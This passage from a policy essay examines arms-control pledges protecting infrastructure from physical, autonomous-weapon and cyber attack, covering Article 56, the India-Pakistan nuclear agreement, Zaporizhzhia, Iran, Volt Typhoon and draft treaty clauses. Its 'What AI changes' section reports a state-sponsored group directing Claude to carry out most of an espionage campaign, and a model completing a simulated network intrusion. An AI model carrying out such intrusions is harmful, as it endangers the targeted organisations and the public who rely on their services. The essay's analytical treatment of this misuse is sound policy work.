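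A signatory could keep its autonomous weapons ready in case the other side used them first. That makes the pledge easier to accept than a ban, but harder to believe. A nuclear state can make its pledge more credible by keeping warheads in storage, but drones have no equivalent because on many of them autonomy is only a setting. Even if a government left the software that recognises people off its drones, a technician could install it overnight.

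## Protecting infrastructure from physical attack

A rule that bans attacks on power stations avoids most of the difficulties with "first", "use" and "autonomous", because it applies to every weapon, regardless of who fired first. Drafters also have more to build on, since the law of war has protected some infrastructure for decades, and India and Pakistan still observe an agreement of this kind.

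### What the law already forbids

Two principles of the law of war, distinction and proportionality, bind every state. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack on such an objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Neither principle gives infrastructure a special status. A power station that supplies an arms factory can be a military objective, and the dispute is then over how much civilian harm is excessive.

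Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, goes further. Article 54 prohibits parties from destroying things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock, waterworks and irrigation, in order to deny people food or water. It makes exceptions for supplies that only the enemy's forces use and for objects that directly support military action, but attacks on those objects may not leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. A state defending itself against invasion may also destroy such things on territory it controls if imperative military necessity requires it.

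Article 56 prohibits states from attacking dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. *Works and installations containing dangerous forces*, a legal summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that this protection can lapse but that reprisals are prohibited. A nuclear power station loses its protection only if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. For a dam to lose protection, it must also be used for something other than its normal function. The owner may mark these sites with three bright orange circles in a row, which are simple enough for a drone's camera to recognise.

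The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan, four of the nine nuclear powers, are not parties to the protocol. Iran signed it but never ratified it. Russia, Ukraine, China and North Korea are parties. Britain and France joined with reservations that declined to guarantee absolute protection for installations that help an enemy's war effort. Britain also reserved the right to respond in kind to serious, deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects, much as many states had reserved the right to retaliate with gas. Customary law, which binds everyone, requires "particular care" around dams and nuclear plants but does not clearly include the detailed rules of Article 56.

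Article 56 also leaves out a great deal. It does not mention uranium enrichment plants, research reactors or the ordinary power grid.

### The agreement between India and Pakistan

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant. India worried about Pakistan's new American F-16s. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer any such strike by bombing nuclear facilities in Mumbai. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) traces how this threat led to a treaty. The two countries' leaders promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their officials drafted the agreement over three rounds of talks. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts but gave it up because India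 suspected it would lead to inspections.

India and Pakistan's agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, has three articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces. Under the first, each country must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. These installations include power and research reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing plants, anywhere else with nuclear fuel or material, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. The second article requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever they change. The third deals with ratification.

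The text makes no exception for sites that support a war effort, which makes it much stricter than Article 56, as Akhtar and Neog (2024) point out in *Through the Sands of Time*. It provides for no inspections, dispute procedure or penalty. The words "aimed at" probably mean that a stray missile would not be a breach, which matters for weapons that can choose the wrong target by themselves.

Each government draws up its own list. According to a 1992 press report citing Pakistani officials, India had left out important sites. Mehmood argues that this would not have been a violation, because the agreement lets each side decide what to declare. That reading is generous, since the text refers to "its nuclear installations and facilities", but neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the rule. The first article protects "any" installation, so the agreement formally prohibits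 attacks on unlisted sites too.

India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities on 1 January 1992. On 1 January 2026, diplomats exchanged the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It was the 35th consecutive exchange.

### Four days in May 2025

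The agreement faced its hardest test after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and both sides then used drones and missiles. On the last night, India hit at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad and another at Sargodha. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict the most serious crisis between the two countries in decades.

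A rumour spread that India had also bombed Kirana Hills near Sargodha, where Pakistan allegedly stores nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center found little evidence for this, mostly false social media posts and video of unknown origin. An Indian air marshal denied the strike, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility (PTI, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*, 2025). The offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations are in the same military district as Nur Khan airbase, but more than a kilometre away from it.

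NTI's *Risky Business* credits this restraint to the "old, paper-thin agreement" of 1988. The fighting alone does not prove that. India wanted to punish militant groups and then to hurt Pakistan's air force, so it had little reason to hit a reactor, and fear of fallout and retaliation might have been enough to stop it anyway. India's handling of its agreements with Pakistan is better evidence. The day after the killings, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed the sharing of the rivers since 1960, but it did not suspend the nuclear agreement and handed over its next list on time.

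### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine, and its exception for power stations that support military operations cannot apply because the plant now generates no electricity. But its six reactors still hold fuel that needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need outside power. Each side routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026).

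In May 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, put five principles to the UN Security Council:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or attack others from it.
2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
4. Everyone should protect the equipment essential to its safety from attack and sabotage.
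5. Nobody should take any action that undermines these principles.

The second principle also restrains whoever holds the site, which many target restrictions do not. The third covers attacks that endanger a reactor without touching it. Neither government signed the principles, however, and the IAEA's inspectors at the plant can report a breach but not stop one.

The third principle has fared worst. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its last power line, reportedly because of military activity, and four diesel generators started automatically. It was the 28th time since the invasion that the plant had depended on them. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), the operators turned off the heating to save fuel, and the IAEA estimated that they had enough for more than ten days. Meanwhile the agency tried to arrange its ninth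 local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line. The two armies have agreed to such truces before, each covering one place for a few days, and these have probably done more to protect the reactors than the general rule has.

Mehmood believes Russia attacked and occupied Ukraine's nuclear plants partly to raise the risk of a radiation leak and so frighten Ukraine's neighbours into pressing for an end to the war. He cites no Russian document to support this. If he is right, the risk of a leak, which is supposed to discourage attacks on reactors, can also be a reason to attack them.

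### Ukraine's power grid

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power stations and substations in October 2022. President Putin presented the first large attack as a response to the bombing of the bridge to Crimea, and Russia's defence ministry has since justified such strikes by saying that the facilities supply Ukraine's army and arms industry. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over the campaign. Its judges considered that even where an installation was a military objective, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. Ukraine has bombed Russian oil refineries, which it says fuel and pay for the invasion.

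The Russian argument is hard to dismiss outright, because the same power lines supply both barracks and hospitals, and the United States and its allies bombed Iraq's grid in 1991 and Serbia's in 1999. For the same reasons, general law protects power grids poorly. Lawyers can argue over whether each substation was a lawful target, but only after the attack, when a city may already have been without heat for a week.

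In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine accepted a 30-day halt to strikes on energy infrastructure, arranged by the Trump administration. The Kremlin's published list of what the halt covered included refineries, pipelines, fuel stores, power stations, substations, nuclear plants and dams. The list gave categories rather than specific sites, and those categories took in thousands of sites across the two countries. Nobody had appointed anyone to judge violations. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement within days, and the halt lapsed in April.

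### Iran's nuclear sites

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, describing its strikes as pre-emptive. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025), it justified the raid as collective self-defence, meaning the defence of an ally, and said the purpose was to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme. Iran replied in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that a state may use force in self-defence "only if an armed attack occurs", and that the three sites were under IAEA safeguards. Iran also claimed self-defence for its own missile attacks on Israel. In *Irans letter to UN Security Council on right of self-defense*, its ambassador, Iravani (2025), maintained that these attacks were proportionate and hit only military targets "and related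 infrastructure", a phrase that could cover a power station.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The American letter to the Security Council called the attacks "necessary and proportionate" (McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*), and its signatory, Ambassador Waltz (2026), complained that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. In April the State Department's top lawyer, Reed Rubinstein, added that the bombing continued an existing war rather than starting a new one (Lewis and Zengerle (2026), in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*). A commentary in the legal journal Just Security called this argument "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". If states accepted it, a government could bomb a nuclear site years after the last exchange of fire without showing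 that it faced a new attack.

By June 2026 Iran had counted 17 American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities and wanted binding rules against any attack on such sites, according to *Iran demands ‘zero-tolerance’ on nuclear strikes* (2026) from the Iranian state television channel Press TV. In July it accused the United States of bombing the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was under construction, and expected the IAEA to condemn the attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026).

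Article 56 would have given these sites little protection even if all three countries had joined the protocol. Fordow and Natanz are enrichment plants, not power stations, and an unfinished reactor with no fuel in it has no radiation to release. The American letters deal mainly with whether the United States had the right to use force. A target restriction should apply whether or not a country has that right. A pledge that exempts attacks in self-defence will exempt nearly every attack, since both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves.

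### Why some sites were spared

| | Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites | Zaporizhzhia | Ukraine's grid | Iranian nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list | Yes, with coordinates | No, only principles | Categories, for 30 days | No |
| Number of places | Few | One plant and its power lines | Thousands | Few |
| Could the owner hit back at similar sites? | Yes | Hardly, since Russia occupies the plant | Partly | Not in the United States |
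| Military use | Some make material for bombs | Russian troops hold it | Serves army and civilians | Attackers feared a bomb |
| Outcome | No known attack since 1988 | 28 spells on emergency power | Repeated strikes | 17 attacks by Iran's count |

The four cases in the table are too few to prove why some sites are attacked and others are spared, but they suggest some answers. Military use alone does not seem to determine it, because India and Pakistan agree not to attack plants that produce material for nuclear weapons. Having a short list of fixed sites is not enough to protect them either, because Iran's sites were few and mostly well known, and their attackers had the coordinates. India and Pakistan could each respond to an attack by striking the other's nuclear sites, while Iran could not do this to its attackers. India and Pakistan also both have nuclear weapons, so it is impossible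 to say how much of their restraint comes from the agreement.

A short list of protected targets is still useful because two rivals can agree on it. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend the agreement to cities and economic targets. Pakistan, whose army is weaker and whose main cities lie close to the border, relies on threatening such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it replied that India should first pull back troops, aircraft and missiles, and India did not take this up. Others have suggested adding large dams. Akhtar and Neog warn that a wider agreement could become too cumbersome to use or too broad to enforce.

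An agreement should start with a few sites whose destruction would hurt both countries, such as reactors and the largest dams near a shared border or river. Water treatment plants and major hospitals could follow if both countries respect the first list. A national grid should probably come last, although the agreement could cover the particular lines and substations that feed a listed reactor much sooner.

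### Putting a list into AI systems

Armed forces already keep no-strike lists of places they may not attack, such as hospitals, embassies and religious sites. The US military also keeps a list of restricted targets, which commanders may attack only under certain conditions. Mehmood presumes, without confirmation, that India and Pakistan load each other's coordinates into their missiles, guns and aircraft as places to avoid. This would be a sensible way to use the lists, and AI would make it easier.

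A list could enter an attack at three stages:

- **Target recommendation.** Software such as Maven would compare every proposed target with the list and refuse to put a match forward. A person should not be able to override this with one click, particularly when operators have very little time for each target.
- **Mission planning.** Before launch, a program would check the weapon's route and the area it may search, and reject any plan in which its blast could reach a listed site.
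- **The weapon itself.** An autonomous weapon would carry a map of exclusion zones and refuse to attack anything inside them.

The third stage matters most for a weapon that searches for its own targets. On 8 May 2025, India reportedly used Israeli Harpy drones against Pakistani air defence radars. A Harpy flies over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source without a person choosing the target. Countries often put air defences around nuclear plants, and Article 56 allows them to. A Harpy with no exclusion zone could therefore dive onto a radar beside a nuclear plant that India has promised not to attack.

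A weapon is safer if it can attack only inside an area set by a commander, for a limited time, than if it can attack anywhere except listed exclusion zones. If planners forget to list a hospital, a weapon that relies on exclusion zones might attack it. A permitted area protects any hospital outside it, including one the planners forgot, and they have to search only that area for protected places. The best arrangement is to use both, with exclusion zones cut out of the permitted area.

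If a weapon's fragments fly 300 metres and its navigation may be 50 metres off, it must be aimed at least 350 metres outside a site's boundary, so the zone around the site must extend at least that far. This requires knowing the boundary, but the India-Pakistan agreement requires only a latitude and longitude for each site and doesn't specify how precise they must be. A latitude rounded to the nearest minute can be off by more than 900 metres. A new agreement should require an outline of each site. It should also require the routes of the power lines and water pipes that keep the site safe, because a zone around the Zaporizhzhia plant alone would not have saved its last power line.

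Generals will resist large zones. A two-kilometre zone around Pakistan's nuclear planning offices would have taken in at least part of Nur Khan, one of the airbases India most wanted to hit, and Pakistan could then have parked aircraft there safely. An agreement therefore needs something like the IAEA's second principle as well. One possible wording is:

"Neither of us will use any weapon to attack a listed site or the lines and pumps that keep it safe. Neither of us will base forces at such a site, except to defend it. Each of us will load the current list into every system that proposes or selects targets."

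### How a list can fail

The oldest problem with lists of protected sites is outdated entries. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but the databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at an address it had left years before. Outdated intelligence may also have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. AI can spread an error from one old record through thousands of decisions. If one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran had rested on such a record, 13 strikes would have gone wrong. Annual updates are enough for reactors, which do not move, but hospitals open and close in wartime, so the software should reject a list that is more than a day or so old.

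Even a correct no-strike list cannot protect a site from a weapon that does not carry the list. The hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was on the American no-strike list when a US gunship attacked it in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off early, without the list. Software could prevent this by keeping a weapon unarmed until the list has loaded, which is a much simpler task than recognising a hospital from the air.

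Exclusion zones also depend on the weapon's ability to determine its position. Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A spoofed drone might calculate that it is over open country when it is above a reactor. The defender could also spoof every incoming drone into calculating that it is above a hospital, so that none attacks. Drones can check their position in other ways, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images, but these methods have errors too. If a drone's estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it could be off by 600 metres after 30 kilometres without a satellite signal. The drone should then widen every exclusion zone by 600 metres, and hold its fire if it can't determine whether it is inside one. An army whose drones keep holding fire under jamming will be tempted to remove the rule, for the same reason that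 Germany stopped surfacing its submarines.

Image recognition can help protect places that no list includes, but it makes its own mistakes. A program may classify a school with lorries parked outside as a barracks, or miss a red cross covered by snow. The program should therefore be able to add protection but never remove it. If the list identifies a building as a hospital, the weapon must not attack it, however military it looks. The drawback is that an enemy can hide troops in a listed building until a person has reviewed the evidence and lifted the protection.

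The remaining danger is that an enemy can learn from a list what its owner values. Some critics of the India-Pakistan agreement fear that the coordinates would help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. This concern is weak for large reactors, which anyone can find on satellite pictures, but stronger for a backup control centre or a hidden fuel store. In north-western Syria, the UN gave Russia and others the coordinates of hospitals to protect them from bombing, and several were bombed anyway. A UN inquiry reported in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out some of the attacks it examined. The hospitals had no means of retaliating, and Russia, which had their coordinates, was an ally of the Syrian government.

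Governments will therefore leave their most secret sites off any list, as India and Pakistan are free to do in practice. A human commander who suspects that an unlisted bunker holds nuclear material can still spare it, but an autonomous weapon will avoid only the places that someone has programmed it to avoid or that it can recognise.

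## Infrastructure pledges against cyberattack

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to put power stations, banks and hospitals off limits to hackers, in some cases through no-first-use pledges. These pledges are the nearest thing to a trial of no-first-use for AI weapons, because cyber tools are as easy to copy and as hard to count as AI software. Companies own most of the targets, and criminals have some of the same tools as armies.

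### Clarke and Knake's treaty

Richard Clarke advised President George W. Bush on cybersecurity. In *War From Cyberspace*, an article for The National Interest, Clarke (2009) argued that cyber war rewards whoever moves first, because a commander who waits may lose his own network or find that the enemy has raised new defences or disconnected from the internet. He added that foreign hackers had reportedly already planted destructive code in the American power grid, and that the United States had probably done the same abroad.

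In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Clarke and Robert Knake proposed a treaty to reduce this danger. It would have banned the first use of cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure, except between countries already in a shooting war or by a country that had itself suffered a cyberattack. It would also have barred states from planting destructive code in each other's power grids and railways in peacetime, and from damaging banks' networks at any time. It would not have banned spying or cyberattacks on military targets. Each government would have been responsible for attacks launched from its territory, including those by private hackers, and would have had to help the victim find the culprits.

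Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, reviewed Clarke's book in The New Republic under the title *The New Vulnerability* and doubted that America's rivals would sign. By Clarke's own account, China's civilian networks were more secure than American ones and its military depended on them less, so China would give up good targets and gain little protection. Goldsmith's February 2011 essay *Cybersecurity Treaties* added that China was placing hostile software in American infrastructure to make up for its weaker conventional forces. NATO had also cited weaker conventional forces when it refused to match Brezhnev's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

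Goldsmith also thought Washington was offering too little. He wrote that a promise to stop doing what everyone knows you do not do is no concession, and the United States had not named any cyber operation it would give up.

Two other specialists disagreed about whether no-first-use was the right form for an agreement. David Elliott, in CISAC's *Weighing the Case For a Convention to Limit Cyberwarfare*, suggested starting with a pledge that covered only disruption "intended to be widespread, long-lasting, or severe". This would separate crippling attacks from everyday hostility, though an attacker could still cut a city's power for an evening and stay below the threshold. James Lewis, in the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict*, called any binding convention that depends on renouncing first use "unworkable". He argued that cyberattack is a behaviour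 and not a technology, so it can't be defined as precisely as the weapons in nuclear treaties.

### What Obama and Xi agreed in 2015

Five years later, the United States and China discussed almost exactly this pledge. Sanger (2015) reported in the New York Times article *US and China seek arms deal for cyberspace* that officials from the two countries were negotiating a commitment not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. Members of the Obama administration compared it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but did not restrict underground tests or the weapons themselves.

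The pledge would have covered power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals, but not most of what Americans were angry about, including the theft of 22 million personnel files from a government agency. The US director of national intelligence had told Congress that this theft was intelligence collection, which the United States also does, rather than an "attack". American officers worried about losing the right to leave hidden code in foreign networks. Knake told Sanger to watch for any rule against "preparing the battlefield".

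A senior official warned Sanger that the leaders might settle for a "generic embrace" of principles newly drafted at the United Nations. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 and 25 September produced roughly that. The two governments welcomed the UN principles and set up a group of experts to discuss norms further, but made no specific pledge about infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, they promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and ministers were to review those answers twice a year. They also promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets. The White House text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* adds a promise to cooperate in stopping malicious activity from their own territory, "consistent with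 their respective national laws", a condition that gave each side a way to avoid cooperating.

The clause on theft seemed to work for a while. The security firm FireEye counted far fewer break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in 2016 than three years earlier. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. The threat of sanctions probably contributed as much to the decline as the text of the deal. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, had delivered that threat in Beijing in August 2015, a few weeks before China became willing to negotiate.

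### The UN norms and Biden's 16 sectors

The UN principles came from a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, who finished their report in July 2015. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, pick out three of the report's eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in violation of their obligations under international law. They should also protect their own infrastructure and respond to requests for help from states whose infrastructure is under attack.

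An operation violates the first norm only if it was already unlawful and the damage was intentional, so Pawlak and Géry conclude that the norm protects less than general international law does. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical.

President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 infrastructure sectors in Geneva on 16 June 2021 that he said should be off limits to attack, "period". Criminals based in Russia had recently forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a main supplier of fuel to the US east coast. Biden warned that the United States would respond if Russia violated that limit. Putin did not accept the list publicly or offer one of his own.

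Biden's list of 16 sectors was the American government's standard catalogue of critical infrastructure. It included energy, water, the defence industry, which no military rival would agree to spare, and "commercial facilities", a category that according to Sanger includes film studios and stadiums. India and Pakistan, by contrast, exchange the coordinates of a few sites. Biden's list covered so much of the American economy that Putin could not have kept a promise not to attack those sectors without ending nearly all Russian cyber operations in the United States. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of a criminal gang that had attacked American companies, but it invaded Ukraine the next month and the cooperation ended.

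### What happened to the power stations

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. It was the first blackout publicly confirmed to have been caused by a cyberattack.

| Date | Target | Effect | Who blamed whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | The US charged Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 |
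| December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power lost for an hour | The same charges |
| January 2024 | Waterworks in Muleshoe, Texas | A tank overflowed | US prosecutors tied the hackers to Russian military intelligence in December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant | Equipment damaged, no loss of supply | Polish investigators pointed to a Russian group within about a month |
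| January 2026 | Caracas | Brief loss of power as US forces flew in | President Trump hinted at an American role the same day |

The attacks on Muleshoe and the Polish plants are the most relevant to a peacetime pledge, because neither the United States nor Poland was at war with Russia. The effects were small, and nobody outside Russia knows whether the hackers chose to limit the damage or failed to do more. It is less clear whether the Ukrainian cases count as peacetime attacks, because Russia had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014 without admitting it.

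In wartime, cyberattacks on infrastructure have so far achieved less than most people expected. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) observes that Russia's cyberattacks on Ukrainian energy and communications during the 2022 invasion were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Russia then used missiles, which do more lasting damage. The cyberattack on Caracas was better timed, but the attacker was far stronger than its victim. The absence of a cyber catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that the norms restrain states, which may have held back mainly because cyberattacks were not very effective.

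The norms have plainly failed to prevent pre-positioning. In February 2024, as Pawlak and Géry recall, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries warned that Chinese state hackers were seeking positions in American infrastructure from which to attack "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States." Microsoft had named the group Volt Typhoon the year before. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, including some on Guam, the Pacific island from which American forces would fight in a war over Taiwan. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and it spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small public electricity company in Littleton, Massachusetts.

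China denies involvement and has accused the United States of inventing the group. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an admission. In February 2026 the security firm Dragos reported that the hackers had kept breaking into American utilities throughout 2025. The intrusions would not have broken the pledge that Obama and Xi's officials discussed, because Volt Typhoon has not turned anything off. Goldsmith's 2011 forecast that China would not give up this option has held up well.

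### Why the victim cannot tell spying from preparation

Hackers who want to steal a power company's files and hackers who want to cut off its power start with the same steps. They have to break into the network, gain wider access, learn its layout and avoid notice. A spy then copies files, while a saboteur waits for an order or changes something in the system. A company that discovers an intruder before that point may not be able to tell which kind it has found.

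Goldsmith concluded that a victim can often confirm that a pledge has been broken only after the attack. Under a nuclear treaty, a state that cheats needs months or years to rebuild a forbidden force, and the other side can use that time to prepare. A hacker already inside a network can attack immediately, leaving the victim no time to prepare.

The choice of target gives some indication of the hackers' purpose. American officials judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because waterworks and small electricity companies hold few secrets worth stealing. In Littleton, the hackers collected information about how the company ran its equipment and laid out its grid. That would help a saboteur, but a cautious intelligence agency might also want it, if only to know what its own government could do in a war.

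The definition of pre-positioning matters for the same reason. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines it as "the covert placement of malware in systems that signals potential future disruption or coercion". Volt Typhoon mostly avoided malware, using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers. A treaty that banned the placement of malware would have missed this best-known case of pre-positioning, so the text should refer to hidden access, however the hackers obtained it.

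### Doubtful attribution

The threat of retaliation is weaker in cyberspace because the victim may not know who attacked. In July 2009 an attack took down American and South Korean websites. Early reports blamed North Korea, but investigators later traced the attack to Miami, and it may have started elsewhere. The same year, researchers found a network run from computers in China that was spying in more than 100 countries. They could not determine whether the Chinese government, private hackers or another country posing as China controlled it.

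Goldsmith imagines an officer telling the president, "Sir, we are 38 percent sure the Chinese did it." A 38% chance of punishment might seem enough to discourage many attacks, but the real chance is much lower. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 30 points and retaliation would cost it 100. Any chance of retaliation above 30% should then deter it. Suppose also that the victim gains 10 points by hitting the right country and loses 40 by hitting the wrong one. If c is its degree of confidence, it should retaliate only when

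10 × c > 40 × (1 − c), which means c > 80%.

At 38% confidence, a sensible victim does nothing. The attacker can work this out, so it expects no retaliation and goes ahead. It only has to keep the victim's confidence below 80% until the crisis is over.

Investigators have become much better at attributing cyberattacks since Goldsmith wrote. In February 2011 nobody outside a few governments knew for sure who had made Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, but by 2015 Sanger could describe it as an American operation. Large attacks on infrastructure have few plausible culprits, and governments now routinely name those they hold responsible. But attribution can still be slow. Nearly five years passed between the first Ukrainian blackout and the American charges. Even a quick answer can be incomplete. After the attack in Poland, the national response team pointed to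 a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, while the security firm ESET blamed a unit of military intelligence. This disagreement hardly matters for a diplomatic protest, but it would matter to a government deciding which headquarters to hit.

False blame is a particular danger for a no-first-use pledge. If a third country cuts the power in one signatory's capital and leaves traces that point to the other signatory, the victim will believe the pledge no longer binds it and may attack a country that kept its promise. Criminals can cause the same confusion, and Mraz notes that state-backed groups increasingly borrow criminals' tools and sometimes employ the criminals.

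Lewis thought that softer norms could help even without verification, by making each side's doctrine clearer to the other. Goldsmith replied that anonymity is "a norm destroyer", since an attacker who can't be identified can't be shamed. Later events support him only in part, because Russia and China have continued their cyberattacks even though governments have named them many times, with evidence that most outsiders accept.

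### What AI changes

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or treated public information as secret.

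Less than a year later, Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations with its AI tool. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because different companies counted different things, but the trend is clear enough. Mraz repeats a far larger estimate of more than 420 million attacks on critical infrastructure in a year, but these must be mostly automated probes, and the total does not show whether states are keeping their promises.

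The models have also improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but developers have since released stronger models.

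Bahrami and colleagues argue that human limits used to constrain cyberattacks. Analysts needed months to study each target, and a team could run only a few operations at once. Making an operation faster also usually made it weaker or harder to control. The researchers expect AI to loosen these limits, and propose comparing how fast an attacker causes damage with how fast the victim repairs it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers cut off power to 50,000 households a day and engineers can reconnect 60,000. No household loses power for long, which is roughly what happened in Ukraine. If AI lets the hackers cut off 90,000 a day, the number without power grows by 30,000 a day and reaches 300,000 after ten days. The blackout persists even though each household eventually gets its power back. If AI also helps the engineers reconnect 90,000 a day, the number without power stops growing.

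So far this is mostly a forecast. Nobody has yet kept a large grid down this way, and several of the paper's contributors work for companies that build or test offensive AI. If the forecast is right, though, cyberattacks are gaining the military value that makes states reluctant to renounce a weapon.

Attackers who can break into a network on the day of an attack could have less need to hide access in it beforehand. States would then give up less by accepting a ban on pre-positioning, but the ban would also protect them less. For now, the stronger effect of AI may be to increase the pressure to use hidden access, because defenders with AI can find and close a hacker's way in sooner. In a crisis, a government that has spent years getting into a rival's grid may feel that it must use its access or lose it.

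Defenders also gain from early access to AI models. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release and gave it first to large software makers and other selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their products before attackers found them. Power and water companies will benefit more slowly because their control equipment often stays in service for decades and they cannot stop a turbine for every update.

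AI can make cyberattacks harder or easier to attribute. Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, and code written by a widely used model probably shows fewer of them. But Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. An AI company could not detect a group this way if the group ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

### Three clauses and one blackout

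A drafter could restrict damage at all times, restrict it only in peacetime, or restrict the hidden access that makes damage possible:

- **No damage ever:** "We will not use any cyber operation to disrupt the other's listed infrastructure, in peace or war."
- **No damage in peacetime:** "We will not use any cyber operation to disrupt the other's listed infrastructure unless we are at war with each other."
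- **No pre-positioning:** "We will not enter, or keep access to, the systems that control the other's listed infrastructure."

The first clause is the simplest. It is also a complete ban, and complete bans have tended to survive war better than partial ones. But an army may sometimes want to shut down a power station that serves a military base. If the clause forbids using software to do this, the army might bomb the station instead, which would leave the people nearby worse off. The clause therefore makes most sense alongside protection of the same sites from physical attack.

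The peacetime clause requires the least of governments and is closest to what American and Chinese officials discussed in 2015. It would have forbidden the attack in Poland. But it allows each side to maintain access to the other's grid in peacetime for use if war starts. A government that knows its rival has this access has more to lose by letting the rival act first, which makes a crisis more dangerous even if both sides keep the pledge.

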